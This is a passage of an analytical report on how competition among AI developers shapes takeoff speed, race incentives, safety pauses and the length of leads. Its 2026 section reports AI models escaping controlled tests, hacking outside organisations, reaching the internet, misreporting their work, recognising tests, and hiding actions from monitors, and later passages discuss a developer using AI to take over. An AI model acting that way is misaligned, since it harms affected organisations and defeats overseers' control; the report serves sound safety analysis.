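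The leading AI developers are close enough for the first effect to be plausible. SpaceX's decision to rent chips to Anthropic looks a little like the second, though SpaceX was still training its own model at the time. AI's position on the curve is hard to tell. The study measured competition by profit margins, and Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, which suggests weak competition. After research and other expenses, it lost money in the third quarter, which suggests strong competition. Firms that hope to win a takeoff may also continue at profits so low that an ordinary manufacturer would quit.

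### Customers or research?

A chip that is answering a customer's question can't run an experiment at the same time. The best estimates of how two developers divide their compute are these:

| Developer and period | Training and research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 70% | About 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
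| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% |

The 2024 row and the 2025 figures for Anthropic are based on spending figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. The last row, the newest, uses Anthropic's prospectus, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the split. That row's research figure includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the remainder is free public access.

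So far, serving customers has brought in enough money to buy more compute for research than it uses. Anthropic received $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026 and spent about $2.4 billion on serving them. After paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, it had about $10.8 billion left, more than the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on compute for research, training and internal use. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that buys the compute for still better AI.

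That loop is slow. Anthropic attributes its recent revenue growth partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. With that delay, chips ordered with revenue from the first month of a 23-month takeoff might not arrive until it was more than half over. In a six-month takeoff, they would arrive after it had ended. Competition for customers therefore does more to pay for research before takeoff than during it.

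Once takeoff has begun, a developer could turn customers away and use the chips that served them to run its automated researchers. If two thirds of its compute was already going to research, switching the rest to research would cut 23 months to about 18. If it started from an even split, like OpenAI's in 2025, the switch would cut 23 months to about 15. Competing for customers builds up a stock of chips that a developer can later divert to research, which is one of the overhangs described in the previous section.

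Anthropic could afford to do this for a while, since it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That would cover more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but only a little over a year at the $103 billion that its largest contracts will cost annually once the suppliers have delivered everything. Some chips would be hard to move because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out, cloud companies run part of the service themselves and a developer may not control that capacity. Anthropic would also lose customers to competitors, which would matter a great deal in a five-year takeoff but hardly at all in a five-month one.

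Commercial pressure can also push research towards quick results. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because a larger effort would have taken longer and market pressure favoured an earlier release. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to automate the company's own research, with a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, competition for customers is also a reason to put more chips into the feedback loop.

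### Secrets and copies

The three developers in the example were slow partly because they shared nothing. If they shared every discovery immediately and never repeated each other's experiments, they would complete the doublings as fast as the single project, in 23 months instead of 45.

The multi-organisation version of the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* implies that sharing might determine whether progress compounds. In an example with invented numbers, three developers each improve by one unit. Each then gains another 0.7 units through its own research and 0.2 through each of the other two. The total is 1.1, so progress compounds. If secrecy halves what they learn from each other, the total falls to 0.9 and each round adds less than the one before.

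Each developer still has good reason not to publish its research, because its papers mostly help its competitors. It would benefit if they published, but they have the same reason not to, so probably none of them will.

Developers now publish less in some respects. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 points, according to Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In October 2026, TIME called a report on companies' work towards self-improving AI "a rare look" at the subject (Perrigo, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, 2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published the same month (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much compute they give to experiments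 that AI directs, or how many of the improvements in their models began as an AI's idea. An outsider would need these figures to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

Developers may also stop selling their best research tools. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes interviews with 25 AI researchers. *AI Isn't Just Improving* reports that 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The sample is small and the answers are forecasts, though Anthropic's three unreleased models and its redactions to METR's report are consistent with them.

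Secrecy hasn't stopped others from following closely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In October the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. Followers can learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs, and by training on a leading model's answers. It isn't clear how much they save this way. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research compute on the final training run. Denain and Wu found this pattern at one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but not at another, Z.ai.

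The four-month gap is also measured between public models. If the leader has been using a better model internally for three months, the real gap is closer to seven months. So secrecy can make the leader look slower than it is, even while slowing the whole field, and an outside observer could mistake the start of a takeoff for a pause in new releases.

### One national project

Merging the companies would end the duplication. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers a single Western project, which would probably need heavy involvement from the American government. The project could pool resources and would give spies fewer targets, but it might suffer from bureaucracy and innovate less.

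According to Epoch AI's figures, the five developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI would take 23 months by itself, the merged project would take about 11 if it used the same share of its compute for research. But if it used its people and chips half as well, it would take about 22 months, almost as long as OpenAI alone.

A merged project could well be less efficient than separate companies. A government would have to choose its managers, whereas competition lets the best-run company pull ahead. Anthropic's systems run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so combining them with everyone else's would take time. If the merger took six months to organise, it would use up half of the 12 months it was supposed to save. Teams inside the project might also compete with each other and hide results, as separate companies do.

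The date of the merger matters too. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so pooling all the companies' computing power would equal about eleven months of growth at that rate. If the companies merged five years before human-level AI and the new project then faced less pressure to expand, it could end up with fewer chips than OpenAI would have had alone, which would delay human-level AI. Merging just before takeoff would be about the fastest option, because the companies would pool chips they had already bought while competing.

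A government might merge rival developers for reasons other than speed. Hadshar and Davidson think a larger American lead could reduce the pressure to race with China, but it might instead persuade China to accelerate. They are very unsure whether a merger would be good overall and tentatively oppose it, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. If China responded by merging its own developers, two projects would replace a dozen companies, and each could have a shorter takeoff than any of those companies would have had alone.

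## Do developers in a race skip the pauses that would lengthen a takeoff?

Developers in a race probably skip long pauses, but competition hasn't stopped them from taking short ones. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training its most capable models, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It held back one large training run for longer.

A pause lengthens the takeoff only if it comes after human-level AI. In the worked example, ten doublings of software efficiency take 17 months. Suppose the developer trains a new model after every two doublings and spends a month testing and securing each one before letting it do research. The five pauses add five months, so the takeoff lasts 22 months.

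A developer that pauses loses time, and if it has rivals, it also loses ground to them, more so the later it pauses. 80,000 Hours (2026) gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. Today its competitors would get about a month ahead, but a competitor whose AI did all of its research might do several months' worth of work in that time.

In the worked example, a developer that stops for three months at the start of takeoff falls one doubling behind an equal rival. If it instead stops for three months after ten doublings, it falls more than five behind, and the rival's software becomes about 38 times as efficient as its own. Even if no doubling can take less than a month, it falls three behind. So the pressure to skip a pause is greatest late in the takeoff, when the AI is most capable and a mistake could do the most harm.

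### A model of cutting corners

The best-known model of this pressure comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
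- μ (mu) measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is small, even a weak team can win by cutting corners.
- s is a team's safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team switches on an AI.

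Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, that level is μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, it is 0.5.

To see why the teams settle there, suppose one of them lowers its safety from 50 to 49 percent. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 more than losing, because the AI works only half the time, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point less likely to work, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to raise or lower its safety.

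The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

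Extra teams make each team less cautious because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to protect. Lower enmity makes teams more cautious because losing is less bad for them. Information also matters. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it, and a leader does the same if it knows that a rival is close behind. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20 percent.

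One exception is that, if enmity is 0.5, the teams are safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Another is that more teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and private information, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

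If the model is right about information, publishing reports like METR's on Anthropic could make the race more dangerous, because rivals would learn how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, which teams may need to reach agreements. The percentages depend on invented values, so only their direction is informative.

The model measures caution in points instead of months. To convert points to months, suppose that full precautions would add 12 months of pauses to a takeoff that otherwise lasts 23 months. A lone developer would take all of them and finish in 35 months. Two hostile teams that knew nothing about each other's capability would pause for six months and finish in 29. Five such teams would pause for a little over two months and finish in about 25. The race would shorten the takeoff by up to ten months without making any research faster.

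### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed gives a firm a better chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each spends a larger share of its portion on speed, so total spending on speed rises and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

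The Chicago model adds up the speed of all the firms, so its result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which splitting one project into three slowed every developer. Suppose three rivals each have a third of the resources and spend nothing on safety. Each would go through takeoff faster than a single project with all the resources only if that project spent more than two thirds of them on safety. Racing firms can therefore be less cautious without being faster, unless rivalry also brings in more chips.

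The model also has a critical number of firms, above which building AGI has negative expected value even for the winner. The firms race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer in a race might not pause. Five equal firms are racing, and there is a 40 percent chance that the first AGI causes a catastrophe. Every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 10 if there isn't one. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue can still expect −0.4 × 30 = −12. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 − 12 = −10.8, so it is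 better off racing.

A worse catastrophe doesn't necessarily give the firm more reason to quit. If the loss were 300 instead of 30, the firm could expect −120 by quitting and −118.8 by staying, so it would still gain 1.2 by staying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about timing, so its size doesn't affect when they deploy.

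This result is much weaker if one firm's caution reduces the risk for everyone. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 30, quitting becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to below 36 percent. If the loss is 300, lowering the chance to below 39.6 percent is enough. A leading developer could easily believe that its decisions matter that much, especially if it expects its rivals to respond.

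In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News. Extra resources bring AGI forward regardless of the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make them safer, because each can then pursue both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

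Neither model includes a research feedback loop or a takeoff whose length can vary. In both, the race ends when a developer builds the AI, and the outcome is either success or disaster. The models therefore describe how much caution a developer gives up to finish first. They can't show how the temptation to skip a pause changes once AI is doing the research, when a developer loses more doublings for each month it pauses but a leader may also be getting further ahead of its rivals.

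### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

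A player who had chosen Unsafe in any round and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more cautious with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found almost no difference. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, and found no sign that it did. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its players behaved differently from those in the other two groups, and the regressions suggest that they took more risks, although one figure's caption gives the opposite direction.

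The rules may explain why a high risk deterred so few people. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player earns about 99 units on average. The game gives a large reward for a tiny lead, as a race for a decisive strategic advantage might.

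The headline finding, that players who fall behind take more risks, is fragile. It comes from an exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just played Safe, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Without an adjustment for each player's first move, the p-value was 0.113. In a simpler version, the relationship was weakly reversed. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

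There is better evidence that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. This was the most consistent result in the main analysis, though it narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned. They also warn that the result doesn't establish cause, since each choice depends on everything earlier in the game.

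Unlike the game's players, real developers have boards, lawyers, safety teams and many competitors, and their mistakes can harm people outside the race. The game also ended at random, so playing Unsafe couldn't end it sooner. The game is evidence that people give up caution when a rival does, but it is little help in estimating how many weeks a company would cut from its testing.

### What developers did in 2026

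Some developers have paused voluntarily. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

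On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

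The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which gave OpenAI a list of faults to repair.

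OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model hadn't met the company's safety standards. OpenAI said it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

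| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The July hack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | At most about six weeks | 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | 1 October |
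| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | About seven weeks until the next Astra release | 17 November, with GPT-6.2 |

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The most likely reason is that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, which it had disclosed a month earlier.

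These pauses are consistent with the models, which predict that developers in a race will be less cautious than a lone developer, but not necessarily that they will take no precautions. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked other companies, and it eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. An AI that attacks other companies immediately creates legal and commercial problems for its owner, so the owner may stop to fix it even with a competitor close behind. There is less pressure to stop for a danger that would appear only in a much more capable model.

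The problems OpenAI paused to fix were also mostly ones its engineers knew how to fix. They could isolate a network or repair a configuration error in days or weeks, but establishing whether a model is trustworthy could take far longer. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. Even the security work left gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

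### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

Anthropic's policy had included a promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In 2025, OpenAI had added an exception to its framework that, according to 80,000 Hours, allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

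The argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that paused alone might let a careless one build the first superintelligence. The pause would achieve very little if the careless company won a few weeks later anyway. But when two developers are almost level, neither has a significant lead, so Anthropic's rule wouldn't require either to pause if both followed it. Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to be least cautious in these close races.

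An exception also makes the commitment less credible to rivals. In the Chicago model, one firm's caution slows the others only if they believe it will last, and they have less reason to believe that when the firm has said it will relax its rules if a rival does. But the players in the experiment tended to match each other's choices, and a player who starts cautiously and then copies the opponent can keep both of them cautious for the whole game. OpenAI's exception could work the same way if its competitors knew that OpenAI would stop holding back after one careless release by any of them.

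OpenAI's exception depends on a competitor releasing a system, so a rival that kept its best model in-house to do research wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic's depends on how far ahead the company is, which could change within weeks during a takeoff. OpenAI slowed Astra down in August under a requirement in its own framework, while Anthropic was saying it had no need to pause. So a rule can slow a company down even when its rivals don't do the same, at least for a few weeks.

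### How many weeks, and did they slow the research loop?

OpenAI's two general stops in training add up to 25 days. If the hold on its largest run delayed everything that depended on it, the total could be as long as eight weeks. The delay was probably closer to 25 days, because smaller training runs and tests continued and researchers could prepare work for later. The field as a whole may not have been delayed at all, because a pause by one company postpones the first human-level AI only if that company would have built it first.

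These stops came before any takeoff, but they give a rough idea of what a developer might do during one. OpenAI's stops took up 25 days, or about 18 percent, of the 20 weeks from mid-July to the end of November. If a developer stopped for the same share of a takeoff that would otherwise last 23 months, the takeoff would last 28 months. That estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI was responding to two serious incidents in a few months and would lose more from each pause during a takeoff. A developer with a safer model might also have less reason to stop.

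The July and September stops did affect the research feedback loop, because they kept OpenAI's best models from doing some or all of their research work. The August pause affected another part of the loop, the training that turns research into better models. If the best models had been making OpenAI's research twice as fast, 11 days without them would have delayed progress by about five and a half days, plus any delay from the halted training. Once AI does all the research, the same stop would delay progress by the full 11 days. That point may not be far off. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework.

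OpenAI's new monitoring could lengthen a takeoff almost as much as its pauses. Automated monitors watch its models for unauthorised activity. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the compute it monitors. If a developer with a fixed number of chips monitored all its research this way, about 83 percent of the chips would be left for the research itself. With λ at 0.6, each doubling would take about 12 percent longer, and a 23-month takeoff would last almost 26 months.

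A developer under pressure might cut this monitoring before cutting a publicly announced pause, because competitors and customers notice when a company postpones a model but can't easily see how much compute it spends on monitoring its own AI.

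## How much delay can the leading developer afford?

The leading developer can delay for about as long as its lead before rivals catch up. That lead is currently a few months over other American companies and probably between six months and a year over Chinese ones. The plan is for the leader to slow down at the dangerous stage of the takeoff, test and secure its AI, and still finish first. A faster takeoff puts the leader further ahead in capability but doesn't give it any more time.

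### Counting in months

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its only rival, and automating research makes it ten times as fast. Once the leader automates its research, it works at ten times the rival's speed for three months, until the rival does the same.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to catch up if the leader stops |
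|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 | 3 months |
| 2 | 21 | 3 months |
| 3 | 30 | 3 months |
| 12 | 30 | 3 months |

If a developer is three months ahead when AI speeds up its research tenfold, its lead grows to the equivalent of thirty months of progress at the old pace. The larger gap gives the leader no extra time, because the rival goes through the same acceleration three months later and can then also make thirty months of progress in three.

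This assumes that each developer speeds up through its own work. If both speed up at the same time, perhaps because they rent the same AI from a third company, the gap is still three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in nine days.

The leader doesn't have to stop completely. At a steady pace of research, six months at half speed uses up as much of the lead as a full stop of three months. A developer can also slow down by moving staff to safety work. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. If a developer moved a fifth of its research effort, with λ at 0.6, its progress would slow by about an eighth, and a three-month lead would last two years. In each case the total delay is three months, so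 the takeoff gets at most three months longer.

A careful leader would delay by less than its full lead, to keep some time for the next problem. It also doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is. If it thinks its lead is three months, give or take two, it can count on only one month.

The best argument that a fast takeoff helps the leader is that AI might speed up safety research too. At ten times the old speed, three months of safety research would produce as much as thirty months did before. But the leader would have to trust the AI doing the research, and a lack of trust in that AI may be why the leader paused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and America's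 lead over China is much shorter than that.

### Some delays cost more than others

A six-week delay may use up less than six weeks of a lead. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from that month to January. He called the delay very substantial for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continued, and in Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

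A rule about which models may do research can cost much more. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates these effects if the wait applies throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
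|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The rule delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, which lengthens the interval between them by roughly two weeks in the first row and one and a half to three months in the second. If a leader with a three-month lead adopted the longer wait alone, it would probably still be first to automate AI research, but a rival would overtake it before the second milestone.

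### How long are today's leads?

| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, since January 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| China behind the United States, by public release | About 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| The same, allowing for unreleased models | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
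| China behind the United States, if it couldn't learn from American models | About 13 months | Institute for Progress |

The last three rows come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which draws on work by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The open-weight gap is probably shorter than the Chinese gap partly because it covers only 2026.

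A single company has to plan around its nearest rival, so the gap in the first row most limits how long it can delay. The gap with China would become the limit only if all the American companies slowed down together.

The Institute for Progress estimated its 13-month lead by comparing American and Chinese computing power, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. By that measure, American developers could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

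Chinese developers win back roughly half of the 13 months through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. They also copy proven techniques and buy datasets more cheaply a few months after the American companies did. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

A follower that depends on the leader would have less to copy if the leader stopped. China might therefore need more than seven months to catch up if American developers paused, and perhaps as many as 13 if it could learn nothing more from their work. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change.

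The main weakness in this argument is that China seems to have copied most successfully in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them in a campaign focused on coding. It has since hidden its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests that distillers now get 90 to 99 percent less data. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so distillers can still train on those. The gap in the skills that drive a takeoff could be much shorter than seven months.

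Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anyone comparing only public models in May would have underestimated Anthropic's position. The leader can underestimate a rival in the same way. If the rival's best public model is five months behind, but the rival has been using a better one internally for three months, the true lead may be only two months.

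ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models back for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The same correction can't be made when comparing two American companies that both hold models back. A developer that delays a release mainly loses customers, since it can keep using the model for research, whereas pausing research reduces the lead that matters in a takeoff.

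### Could a few months be decisive?

Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could make one project strong enough to take over the world, and he put the chance at 30 percent or more. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He argues from military history. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If technology moves ten times faster, a three-year lead gives the same advantage that a 30-year lead used to. If it moves 100 times faster, a lead of under four months does.

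Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo expects a company to guard its secrets better than a whole economy can. He also expects research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that will be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. A company with patient investors can also go years without selling its discoveries.

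Weaker rivals could unite against the leader. He answers that AI research is hard to share because so much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also count as a single project with a decisive advantage, and he expects only a few people would control it.

Kokotajlo later decided that a key part of this argument was wrong. He had listed the things that could change a lead:

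- Spies, hackers, leaks and departing staff shorten it. So does refusing to sell discoveries, if the leader then runs short of money.
- Private discoveries lengthen it, since only the leader can use them. The leader may also attract more talent, investment and user data, or lobby for rules that hold its rivals back.

The leading developer's collection of private discoveries may keep growing while its lead in time shrinks, because general progress can speed up. Suppose the leader has 100 discoveries that its rival lacks, and each developer gains 100 a year, mostly from published research. The leader is then one year ahead. If published research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 discoveries a year and can match those 100 in about five weeks. The leader would need 1,000 private discoveries to stay a year ahead.

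How much this matters depends on where the leader's progress comes from. A general speed-up shrinks the lead when developers learn mostly from each other, but the lead stays roughly constant in time, as in the first table, when a developer's own AIs make most of its discoveries in private. Takeoff would probably move developers towards private discovery. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. On Epoch AI's central estimates, even OpenAI probably had less than 14 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

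Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could take control through lobbying and political campaigning. By his original numbers, though, a lead of a few months is decisive only if technology advances close to 100 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

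Bostrom reached a similar conclusion assuming a fast takeoff. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets out his reasoning. An AI project avoids many of the inefficiencies and divided loyalties that slow human organisations, so the leader can reach superintelligence quickly and keep its methods secret. It can then disable competing projects. Even if a rival learned what the leader was doing, it would need time to switch to the same approach.

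A short takeoff makes a single winner much more likely, though it doesn't lengthen the time the leader can pause without losing its lead. If takeoff lasts one week, a developer with a three-month lead could pause for eleven weeks and still have superintelligence before its rival began. If it lasts three years, a leader that doesn't pause still has 33 months to go when its rival begins, and the two develop side by side for most of the takeoff.

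Wu objects that being first doesn't guarantee control. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but didn't dominate it. Stopping a takeover may take less capability than carrying one out, and the leader might run into diminishing returns while others catch up.

A temporary advantage also tempts the leading developer to eliminate future competition. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly that will end next year, which its owner must use or lose. The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse. A developer with a decisive advantage for three months could use that time to work on safety or to make sure it never has a rival again.

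### The two endings of *AI 2027*

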